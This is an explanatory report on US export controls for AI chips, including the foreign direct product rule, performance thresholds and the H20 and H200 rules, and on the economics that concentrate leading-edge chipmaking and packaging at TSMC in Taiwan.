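# Export controls on AI chips and chipmaking, and the role of TSMC

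## What are AI chips and export controls?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. Export controls on AI chips require a seller to get a government licence before shipping certain processors, or the machines that make them, to certain countries and companies. The United States has the most far-reaching controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces them, issued the first of these rules on 7 October 2022 and aimed them chiefly at China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised and widened them a year later, and the latest revision took effect on 19 November 2026.

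TSMC, a company in Taiwan, makes most AI chips. The US government can therefore influence who builds powerful AI by influencing what TSMC ships, as long as US law applies to those shipments.

### From a design in California to a server

Nvidia, a Californian company, designed the H100, an AI chip with about 80 billion transistors that went on sale in 2022. It used specialised design software, which comes mostly from American firms. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends its layouts to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which is a company that manufactures other firms' designs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, which include the H100, and that TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips.

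TSMC builds the circuit in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines then etch away or deposit material where the pattern falls. The finest layers at the leading edge, meaning the newest processes in volume production, depend on extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Foundries name each generation of process, or node, in nanometres, but the names no longer match the size of anything on the chip.

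A processor as fast as the H100 would sit idle much of the time if data reached it slowly, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor. Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a finely wired base, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's main packaging technology is CoWoS. Specialist assembly and test companies do similar work for other chips. Server makers typically put eight H100s in one machine, and a data centre links thousands of those machines into a cluster. An AI developer may own the cluster or rent time on it from another country.

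American engineers did much of the design work, but most of the manufacturing took place abroad. A law that covered only goods leaving the United States would therefore miss many of the chips they designed.

### What the law requires of a seller

The American rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines which goods are "subject to the EAR", meaning that the agency claims authority over them. These include all goods in the United States, all goods of American origin wherever they are, and foreign goods in which controlled American parts exceed a set share of the value. That share is generally 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for the few states that the United States lists as supporters of terrorism or holds under a unilateral embargo. Under the foreign direct product rule, some foreign goods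 with no American parts are also subject to the EAR.

An item subject to the EAR needs a licence only in some cases, depending on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of sensitive items, each with a classification number. AI chips above set performance levels fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090.

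Whether a seller needs a licence for those chips depends on where they are going and where the buyer is headquartered. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counted about 45 countries to which shipments need a licence after the November 2026 rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. For those five, BIS exempts buyers with American headquarters if the seller files reports. Anywhere else, a seller needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS added this headquarters test in October 2023 to stop such companies from buying through foreign subsidiaries, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

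A controlled item can still need a licence after its first sale. This applies to *reexports*, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and to transfers within a single foreign country. A distributor in Malaysia that sends an H100 server on to Shenzhen needs American permission, even if it is not an American company and bought the server lawfully.

When a seller applies for a licence, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the application under a stated policy, which often matters more than the licence requirement itself. Under a *presumption of denial*, BIS refuses unless the applicant gives it a reason to approve. This was the policy for AI chips bound for China from October 2023. Under a *presumption of approval*, which now applies to most shipments to the United Arab Emirates, BIS approves unless there is a reason to refuse. *Case-by-case review* has no presumption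 either way. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review in January 2026. Terms that BIS published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal of rules, cap total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States. A seller still needs a licence under any of these policies, so a headline that says the United States has "allowed" a chip usually means only that BIS will now consider applications for it.

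BIS also restricts specific buyers through its Entity List, which names foreign parties that may not receive controlled goods without a licence, whatever rules apply to their country as a whole. The Chinese technology company Huawei has been on the list since 2019. Listed companies may try to buy through unlisted affiliates, and in 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) then suspended the affiliate rule for a year, until 9 November 2026, unless it prolongs the suspension.

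### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC. TSMC makes the wafers in Taiwan, a Taiwanese firm packages them, and the finished chips go to China. They never enter the United States and may contain no American parts, so the 25 per cent test does not cover them, but the foreign direct product rule does. The version for AI chips, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, works as follows.

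1. **How TSMC made the chip.** The rule applies if the chip is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines that as the immediate product of using it. The rule also applies if a "major component" of the factory is itself such a product. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including test equipment, and it counts even if a company built it outside the United States. Leading-edge factories rely on American tools for depositing, etching and inspecting material, so TSMC's output meets this condition.
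2. **What the chip is.** It must fall under one of the listed classifications, such as 3A090. A simple controller for a washing machine does not, even if it comes off the same production line.
3. **Where it is going.** Until January 2025 this version applied only if the seller knew that the chip was going to certain countries or to a company with headquarters in an arms-embargoed one. BIS then extended the rule to every destination, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide scope.
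4. **Whether the shipment needs a licence.** The earlier steps only make the chip subject to the EAR. The ordinary rules on destination and buyer then apply, and for a Chinese buyer they require a licence. TSMC, a Taiwanese company shipping from Taiwan, has to obtain it from BIS.

BIS presumes that certain advanced chips exceed the performance limits, even if the customer in Shenzhen says its design falls below them. The foundry has to overcome that presumption before it can treat the chips as uncontrolled. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the November 2026 rule removed some of the ways to do this when the designer or its parent is in China or another country of concern. A chip also remains subject to the EAR when it is put inside a foreign-made server.

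BIS wrote a version of the rule with Huawei in mind, and it applies to some companies on the Entity List. This version has almost no product test. It covers any item that meets the production test, so ordinary phone processors can need a licence, as AI chips can.

Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* rightly calls the basic idea "a pretty long reach for jurisdiction". It has practical force because TSMC's most advanced factories need American machines, spare parts and software, and its largest customers are American companies. A manufacturer that could do without all of these would have much less reason to apply to BIS for a licence.

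### Why governments control hardware and not software

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, or *compute*. Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make compute the easiest of these to govern.

Compute is *detectable* once it is assembled into a large cluster. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a great deal of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. A crate of chips on its way to a buyer is no easier to spot than other electronics, which matters a good deal for smuggling.

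Computing power is *excludable*, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same processing time at once. Many people can use a published algorithm at once, and withdrawing the original does not remove the copies they have downloaded. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the American government's failure in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. With narrow exceptions, the export rules in the EAR do not cover unclassified software that its owner has published without restriction. In January 2025 BIS added a control on the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the rule containing this control, and it removed the control in November 2026.

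Renting makes it harder to exclude Chinese companies from using AI chips, because they can use chips in a foreign data centre without importing them. BIS had earlier advised that the rules don't cover providers of computing capacity, since they ship nothing to their customers. The November 2026 rule requires licences for chips in data centres that provide large amounts of compute to such companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this rule as a significant exception to the earlier advice.

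Compute is also *quantifiable*. Officials can count chips and measure their speed, so they can write rules with numerical limits. Nobody has a comparable unit for a research team's talent. Chips also come from a *concentrated supply chain*. One company makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, and only a handful of companies operate at several other steps. A government that has the cooperation of those companies does not have to rely on policing every buyer.

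Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and no other input "high" on any of them. These ratings are their own judgements, though, and while the market is concentrated now, other countries can spend money to change that.

The main doubt is how much compute AI will need. Suppose that each year better algorithms halve the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. A developer with an eighth of the leader's chips would then reach the leader's present level in three years. The algorithms spread easily, for the reasons just given, and developers can also compress a finished model to run on weaker hardware. Sastry and colleagues themselves list algorithmic progress among the limits of governing AI through compute, along with specialised models that could be dangerous despite needing few chips.

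Defenders of the controls reply that the leader can use the better algorithms too. In those three years it will have applied them to eight times as many chips and moved further ahead. Chips also matter after training, because serving a model to all its users generally takes many times the compute of training it. A country short of chips might train a strong model but be unable to offer it widely.

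Whether falling compute needs undermine the controls depends on what the controls are for. The reply is a good one if the purpose is to keep a lead, although it assumes that more compute will keep producing more ability, as it has so far. It helps little if the controls are meant to stop a rival from gaining a particular dangerous ability, because by the same reasoning the rival would gain it a few years later.

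### What the controls are for

The official reasons for the controls are mostly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) said it aimed to limit the ability of countries of concern to modernise their armed forces and violate human rights. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) quotes the bureau citing advanced weapon systems and military uses of AI.

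Lawyers who advise companies on the rules see a broader purpose. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) interprets the agency's primary concern as continued American leadership in AI. Morrison Foerster describes a long effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can obtain for both civilian and military frontier models.

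The Chinese government rejects the security rationale and calls the policy containment, meaning an attempt to hold back China's development. The headquarters test gives some support to that charge because it covers a Chinese maker of shopping software as fully as an arms manufacturer. The usual American answer is that both can use the same chip, and an exporter has no good way of telling which one will. BIS's recent decisions don't fully match either account. It now considers some sales of AI chips to China case by case, and its November 2026 rule exempts data centres whose computing for Chinese companies only runs commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which videos or products a user sees.

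## Why is leading-edge chipmaking concentrated in TSMC and Taiwan?

TSMC earned 72.5 per cent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market research firm TrendForce reported in The Tribune (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9 per cent and the Chinese foundry SMIC third with 5.4 per cent. TSMC's share had risen from 64.4 per cent in 2024 to 69.9 per cent in 2025, according to the TrendForce tables in Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). Samsung's share was 12.4 per cent at the start of 2023, according to *中芯進逼三星搶當晶圓二哥 全球排名恐將洗牌* (2026) from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, and has since fallen by more than half.

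A second research firm, Counterpoint, defines the market slightly differently and gets similar results. Voltgrid News' *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (2026) reports its latest figures as 75 per cent for TSMC, 6.4 per cent for Samsung and about 5 per cent for SMIC. Samsung's figure is on the high side because Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* includes the work Samsung's foundry does for the company's own chip business.

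### Revenue, capacity and AI chips

These shares understate how much AI developers depend on TSMC. Foundries also make simple chips for cars, televisions and power supplies on old nodes, where many companies compete. AI chips need advanced nodes, which the industry usually defines as 7 nm and below.

By a rough calculation, TSMC probably has more than 90 per cent of the foundry market for chips at 7 nm and below. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC reported sales of $40.2 billion and said that 77 per cent of its wafer revenue came from these advanced nodes. If wafers brought in at least four fifths of its sales, and packaging and other services the rest, it earned between $25 billion and $31 billion from advanced wafers. Samsung and SMIC together earned about $6.3 billion from all their foundry work. Even if all of that had come from advanced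 nodes, TSMC would still have had about 80 per cent of the market, and much of it came from older nodes, especially at SMIC. The calculation leaves out UMC and GlobalFoundries, which don't make chips this advanced, and Intel, which makes them mostly for itself.

TSMC's share of advanced capacity is probably somewhat lower than its share of advanced revenue, because it charges more per wafer. According to Evertiq, it shipped slightly fewer wafers in the last quarter of 2025 than in the previous quarter but earned 2 per cent more. Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* gives three main reasons for its growth that year: repeated price rises, its volume at the leading edge and its packaging business.

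The concentration is even greater for AI chips. TSMC makes the main accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The most important accelerators it doesn't make are Huawei's, which SMIC produces. TSMC's accounts don't give an exact figure for AI chips. Its high-performance computing category made up 68 per cent of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* points out that this category is broader than AI. It includes ordinary processors for servers and personal computers.

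Most of this production takes place in Taiwan. TSMC is bringing up its 2 nm process in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, according to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), and its first 3 nm factory abroad, in Arizona, is not expected to start volume production until the third quarter of 2027. So for now, all of its 2 nm and 3 nm chips come from Taiwan. Those two nodes accounted for 41 per cent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026).

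Chinese foundries have added much capacity in recent years without gaining on TSMC. The three largest together had 8.5 per cent of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, down from about 9.7 per cent in 2022, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). They mostly added capacity for older nodes, while demand grew for advanced ones.

### What a factory costs

In July 2026 TSMC announced that it would invest another $100 billion in Arizona. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said this would probably pay for four or more factories, including packaging plants, an average of at most about $25 billion each.

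A foundry has to recover that money from the wafers it sells. Suppose it spends $25 billion on a factory, and assume, in round numbers, that it writes the sum off over five years and can process 25,000 wafers a month. The factory then costs about $17,000 per wafer if it runs full and about $33,000 if half full, before staff, chemicals or electricity. A company that can't be sure of filling a leading-edge factory has a strong reason not to build one.

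TSMC can be fairly sure of filling its fabs. Its advanced lines are already full, and 聯合新聞網's *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* (2026) cites an industry commentator who puts its overall utilisation at 96 per cent in 2026, reaching 100 per cent by the end of the year. TSMC can also use equipment for longer than a company with a single advanced process could. For example, it has been converting 5 nm machines to make 3 nm chips.

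Because of the shortage, TSMC can sell capacity to another customer when American law stops it from serving a Chinese designer. Compliance therefore costs TSMC little at present, though it would cost more in a slump.

TSMC now spends far more than most rivals could fund from foundry sales. TSMC (2026) reported capital expenditure of $40.9 billion for 2025, more than three times the revenue of Samsung's foundry business that year ($12.6 billion). TSMC's budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that analysts expect about $75 billion on average for 2027, and that the Swiss bank UBS expects $90 billion.

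Chipmakers also have to invest years ahead. Wei said it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach high volume. A rival that set out today to match TSMC's next process would reach high volume in the early 2030s and would have to compete with what TSMC sells then.

Still, cost can't be the whole explanation. Samsung could pay for leading-edge factories out of its very large profits from memory chips, and governments have offered to pay part of the cost for other companies. TSMC's rivals can also buy the same machines it uses. TSMC doesn't plan to adopt ASML's newest lithography machines, known as High-NA, until 2030, and an analyst on its October call suggested that this put it behind some competitors. Wei replied that later adoption was no disadvantage, because by then the machines would be mature and cheap enough for volume production. He has an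 interest in saying so, but so far customers have behaved as if they agree with him.

### Why a follower's chips cost more

What TSMC does have is better *yield*, the fraction of the dies on a wafer that work. (A die is the piece of silicon that holds one chip's circuit.)

In the simplest model of yield, defects such as specks of dust or badly formed wires fall on the wafer at random. Let *D* be the average number of defects per square centimetre and *A* the area of a die. The die then has *A* × *D* defects on average, and the probability that it has none is

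Y = exp(−A × D)

An AI chip such as the H100 has a die of about 8 square centimetres. If a foundry has 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the average die has 0.8 defects and the yield is exp(−0.8), or about 45 per cent. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre the yield is exp(−1.6), or about 20 per cent.

A standard wafer, 30 centimetres across, fits about 65 dies of this size. The better foundry gets 29 working chips from it and the worse one gets 13. If both spend the same on a wafer, each working chip costs the worse foundry 2.2 times as much. To offer customers the same price per working chip, it would have to charge 45 per cent as much for a wafer as the better foundry does.

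The penalty depends heavily on the size of the die:

| Die area | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.2 defects per cm² | Extra cost per good chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 cm² (typical of a phone processor) | 90% | 82% | 11% |
| 4 cm² | 67% | 45% | 49% |
| 8 cm² (a large AI chip) | 45% | 20% | 123% |

A foundry with twice as many defects can therefore still compete for phone chips by accepting a lower margin, but it will struggle to win orders for large AI chips.

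A foundry reduces defects mainly by making more wafers. Engineers test the finished dies, trace failures to a particular machine or step, change something, and check the next batch. A foundry with many orders repeats this cycle more often and finds rare faults sooner. A foundry that is behind has poor yield, which deters customers, and with fewer orders its yield improves slowly.

Phone chips have usually given TSMC a convenient way to start a new process, since phone makers order small dies in huge numbers and want the newest process first. By the time the designers of large chips move to a node, TSMC has already done much of its learning on phone orders. Counterpoint Research's account of late 2025 fits this pattern, in which phones and personal computers were driving TSMC's 3 nm growth while Nvidia's large Blackwell AI chips were on a 4 nm process.

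Even TSMC expected early production of 2 nm chips to take 3 to 4 percentage points off its gross margin in the second half of 2026. It can afford that with a gross margin of about 66 per cent, but a foundry close to breaking even would lose money on every new node while it was still learning to make the chips.

The model overstates the follower's disadvantage. Real defects tend to cluster, so more dies have no defects than the formula predicts. Designers also build spare processing units into large chips and switch off the faulty ones, so Nvidia can sell many dies that have a defect. Both effects help the foundry with the higher defect rate more, which narrows the cost gap, but I know of no reason to think they close it.

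### Customers, suppliers and the state

A chip designer has to show its foundry the full layout of a product long before the product goes on sale, and in a shortage it depends on the foundry to allocate capacity fairly. TSMC sells no chips of its own, so it has no competing product that would benefit from a customer's secrets or delays. Samsung and Intel do compete with some potential foundry customers, because Samsung sells phones and phone processors and Intel sells processors for servers and personal computers. Wei told investors in July that almost all the companies designing processors for AI data centres were already TSMC's customers, whichever of the three main architectures won.

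This kind of trust is an advantage, but customers will do without it when they have to. Samsung made the processors for Apple's early iPhones while the two companies were competing in phones. Apple moved production to TSMC only in the mid-2010s, once TSMC could make as many chips as Apple needed.

Switching foundries is expensive because engineers design each chip for a particular manufacturing process. Moving to another company's process means redoing much of that work and testing the result again. TSMC also makes it easier for customers to stay by designing A13, a process due in 2029, so that they can reuse their designs from A14, due in 2028.

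TSMC also benefits from having its factories and suppliers close together. Its main sites in Hsinchu, Taichung, Tainan and Kaohsiung lie along one high-speed railway on Taiwan's west coast, with suppliers of chemicals, parts and packaging nearby. Engineers can reach another factory the same day when a machine malfunctions. Building abroad is less profitable. TSMC expects its new foreign factories to reduce the company's gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later. Those factories will make only a minority of its chips, so their margins must be well below the company's average. Part of the difference comes from higher wages and smaller scale, and the forecast doesn't separate these from the effect of being farther from suppliers.

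The Taiwanese state made TSMC possible. In the 1970s a government laboratory, the Industrial Technology Research Institute, licensed chipmaking technology from the American company RCA and trained engineers to use it. Morris Chang, who had spent most of his career at Texas Instruments before running the institute, founded TSMC in 1987. The government supplied about half of the capital, and the Dutch electronics company Philips supplied more than a quarter. Few private investors wanted to back a company that would only manufacture other firms' designs, because hardly any firms designed chips without having their own factory.

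State funding is a better explanation for why TSMC started in Taiwan than for why it leads today. Other governments have also spent heavily on chipmakers, with much less success. TSMC grew alongside companies such as Nvidia, which could operate without their own factories because TSMC made their chips. Their orders gave TSMC the production volume that its yields depend on.

### Packaging as a second bottleneck

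Replacing a large die with several small ones eases the yield problem. In the table above, the penalty for a foundry with twice the defects is 123 per cent on an 8 square-centimetre die but only 49 per cent on a 4 square-centimetre one. But joining the small dies requires advanced packaging, where TSMC also leads.

Engineers measure these packages against the *reticle limit*, the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, about 8.6 square centimetres. TSMC makes CoWoS packages 5.5 times that size with a yield above 98 per cent, according to *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026). TSMC plans a version 14 times the limit for 2028, with room for up to 20 stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Wei said in October that he believed no other company was mass-producing packages even five times the limit.

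Packaging yield matters because a failed package can waste all the processor dies and memory stacks in it, which have already passed their tests. At a 98 per cent yield, a customer loses one set of these expensive parts in fifty, while at 85 per cent it would lose about one in seven. A packaging service with the lower yield would have to charge much less to make up for that loss.

TSMC controls CoWoS capacity, although it outsources some steps to other packaging companies. It doesn't publish each customer's share, but analysts generally estimate that Nvidia takes more than half, leaving other AI chip designers to compete for the rest. Demand for advanced packaging still exceeded supply in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures in Voltgrid News. TSMC is spending 10 to 20 per cent of its 2026 budget, or roughly $6 billion to $13 billion, on packaging, testing, mask making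 and other items combined.

The packaging bottleneck looks easier to relieve than the wafer bottleneck. A packaging plant costs less than a leading-edge wafer factory, and another company can package dies that TSMC has made. Intel offers a rival method, EMIB, which connects dies through small silicon bridges instead of a large silicon base under the whole package. Wei acknowledged that competitors were offering attractive prices in some cases, but insisted that CoWoS was still customers' first choice.

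### Samsung, Intel and Rapidus

Samsung and Intel both had 2 nm-class products on the market before TSMC did. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) dates Samsung's Exynos 2600 and Intel's Panther Lake to the first quarter of 2026 and forecasts the first device with a TSMC 2 nm chip for the third quarter.

The Exynos 2600 and Panther Lake are weaker evidence of a challenge to TSMC than they seem. The Exynos 2600 is a phone processor, and Panther Lake is a laptop processor that Intel assembles from several small dies. A defect rate that is tolerable for small dies can be too high for large AI chips. Each company was also its own customer, so it could accept a yield that an outside buyer would refuse. Neither publishes regular yield figures for these processes, so orders are a better guide. TSMC's 2 nm process brought in 8 per cent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter, or roughly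 $3 billion to $3.7 billion. Samsung's entire foundry business brought in $3.26 billion in the previous quarter.

Samsung is the nearest substitute for TSMC. Counterpoint Research has described its progress on leading-edge yields as gradual and says its main task is still to improve the yield of SF2, its 2 nm process. But in July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for Samsung to make its chips until 2033. Samsung's foundry also makes the base dies that sit under stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and Evertiq reports that the foundry returned to profit at the end of 2025. Some customers may turn to Samsung because TSMC is full. If they do, the extra volume should help Samsung improve its yields, which is probably the most plausible way for the gap to narrow.

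Intel has advanced factories, experience and strong support from the American government, but it has lacked outside customers for its wafers. In July 2025 it warned investors that it might pause or abandon its next process, 14A, if it could not find a significant outside customer. Making its own processors gives Intel some volume to learn from, but TSMC now also learns from making processors for Intel's competitors.

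Rapidus is a Japanese company founded in 2022 with government money and technology from IBM. It started a pilot line in Hokkaido in 2025 and aims to mass-produce 2 nm chips in 2027. It lacks the experience with earlier nodes and the large phone-chip orders that help a chipmaker improve its yields. It hopes to compete by making small batches quickly, which might suit some designers but would not replace TSMC's volume.

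Elon Musk's companies are planning their own chip factory, called Terafab. In October Wei said that TSMC was discussing whether it could use the project's capacity, and that TSMC would have to run any factory involved. The talks may come to nothing. But if such a wealthy buyer does ask TSMC to run its factory, it will be because the expertise to run one is harder to buy than the building.

Intel, Samsung and Rapidus would be of little use to a Chinese designer that TSMC had to turn away. Intel is American, and Samsung and Rapidus rely on American tools, so the foreign direct product rule can apply to their AI chips as it does to TSMC's. A stronger Samsung or Intel would make the world less dependent on Taiwan without weakening the controls much.

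## How do the rules decide which chips may be sold to whom?

The American rules classify an AI chip mainly by its speed, whichever foundry makes it. BIS uses two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, and a chip that reaches certain thresholds falls under classification 3A090. BIS has changed the measures or the thresholds several times since 2022, more than once because Nvidia had designed a chip that fell just below the thresholds.

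### How BIS measures a chip

AI software spends most of its time multiplying pairs of numbers and adding each result to a running total. Chipmakers count one multiplication and one addition as two operations. BIS defines TPP as

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. A chip can usually process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by the bit length gives roughly the same TPP for both. If the results differ, the highest counts. The formula uses "dense" operations, which means that skipping zeros does not raise a chip's TPP. Product brochures often print a figure twice as high, on the assumption that half the numbers are zero.

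The second measure relates this speed to the size of the chip:

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area (in square millimetres)

Only dies with the three-dimensional transistors that foundries use at about 16 nm and below count towards the area. In October 2023 BIS set these thresholds:

| TPP | Performance density | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,800 or more | any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
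| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | 3A090.b |

The rules were somewhat looser for chips in the weaker group, 3A090.b. In 2023 BIS created an exception that let companies ship some of them to China without a licence, provided they notified BIS first and it did not object.

Without the density test, a designer could get around the TPP limit by splitting a large chip into smaller ones. Five dies that together matched an H100 would each have a TPP of about 3,200, well under 4,800, and the buyer could link them together. With the test, each die would still fall under 3A090.a because its performance density would be about 19, the same as the whole chip's. The designer would need ten dies to get each one's TPP below 1,600, and the buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips.

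A designer can also lower the density by spreading the same computing power over more silicon, but this soon becomes expensive. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs a die of about 750 square millimetres to stay below a density of 3.2. A die that large is close to the reticle limit and has a poor yield.

### The H100, the H20 and a Blackwell chip

The H100 performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 limit.

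Nvidia designed the H20 for China. It uses the same 814 square-millimetre die as the H100 but with most of its computing power disabled. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. Its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9, just under the limit of 3.2. The H20 therefore falls outside 3A090 altogether.

The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100's. It performs about 2,250 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. Its two dies total roughly 1,600 square millimetres, so its density is about 22.

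BIS generally exempts chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, unless their TPP is 4,800 or more. The exemption therefore did not cover Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games with a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia responded with a slightly slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D.

### Limits and redesigns, 2022 to 2025

The first rule, in October 2022, also set a limit of 4,800 on speed multiplied by bit length, but it covered only chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but had a link speed of 400. It later reduced the H100's link speed too and sold the result as the H800.

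Slower links slow down training when thousands of chips work on one model together, because the chips constantly exchange intermediate results. Engineers can make up for part of the loss by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less. The H800 still had the H100's full speed for AI arithmetic.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls, and added the density test. To meet the new limits, Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 85 per cent less computing power than the H100. The revised limits therefore weakened the chips China could legally buy far more than the original ones had.

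The rules did not restrict memory, however, and the H20 can read from its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. This speed matters when a finished model answers questions, because the chip has to read nearly the whole model from memory to produce each fragment of a word for a single user. With a model that occupies 70 gigabytes, the H20 can do this about 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times. A chip serving many users at once can use each reading for all of them, and the H100 then has the advantage because its arithmetic is faster. The H20 was thus useful for running models but weak for training them.

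In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. The rule largely exempted 18 close partners of the United States and kept the presumption of denial for countries under arms embargoes. It allocated most other countries 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Its main aim was to keep large clusters from being built in countries where American officials had little control over who used them. Companies were to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

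In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that the company now needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or link speed. BIS can use such letters to impose a requirement on a single company without changing the published thresholds. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory and orders it could no longer use. In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20, which had not changed since April, and it began to do so in August.

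### The January 2026 rule on the H200

The H200 has the same processor as the H100, and therefore the same TPP of about 15,800, but it has more memory and a memory speed of 4,800 gigabytes per second. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into a rule, effective 15 January 2026, that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips.

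To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The limits are so high because the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second. The B200 exceeds both limits.

BIS also restricted the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. That ruled out Nvidia's earlier approach with the A800, H800 and H20, which was to design a new model for China that just met the limits.

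BIS also caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at half of its American deliveries. It measures both in total TPP and counts American deliveries from the product's launch to the date of the application. A company that had delivered a million H200s to American users could send 500,000 to China, while the cap for a model sold only in China would be zero. The cap for an older product like the H200 hardly grows any more because American customers have moved on to newer chips.

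An applicant must also certify that the exports will not delay any existing or future order from an American customer for any of its advanced chips. It must certify too that they will not divert foundry capacity anywhere in the world from chips of a similar or more advanced node for American users. Taken literally, this is hard to promise for newly manufactured H200s, though much easier for chips already in a warehouse. TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips on closely related processes, and its advanced lines are full.

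The applicant must also confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence users and describe the security of the site where they will go. It must name any remote users who are in China, Russia or six other listed countries, or whose headquarters are there. A buyer that rents out computing power may not pass on models trained on the chips to users the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. An independent American laboratory must check each shipment before it leaves.

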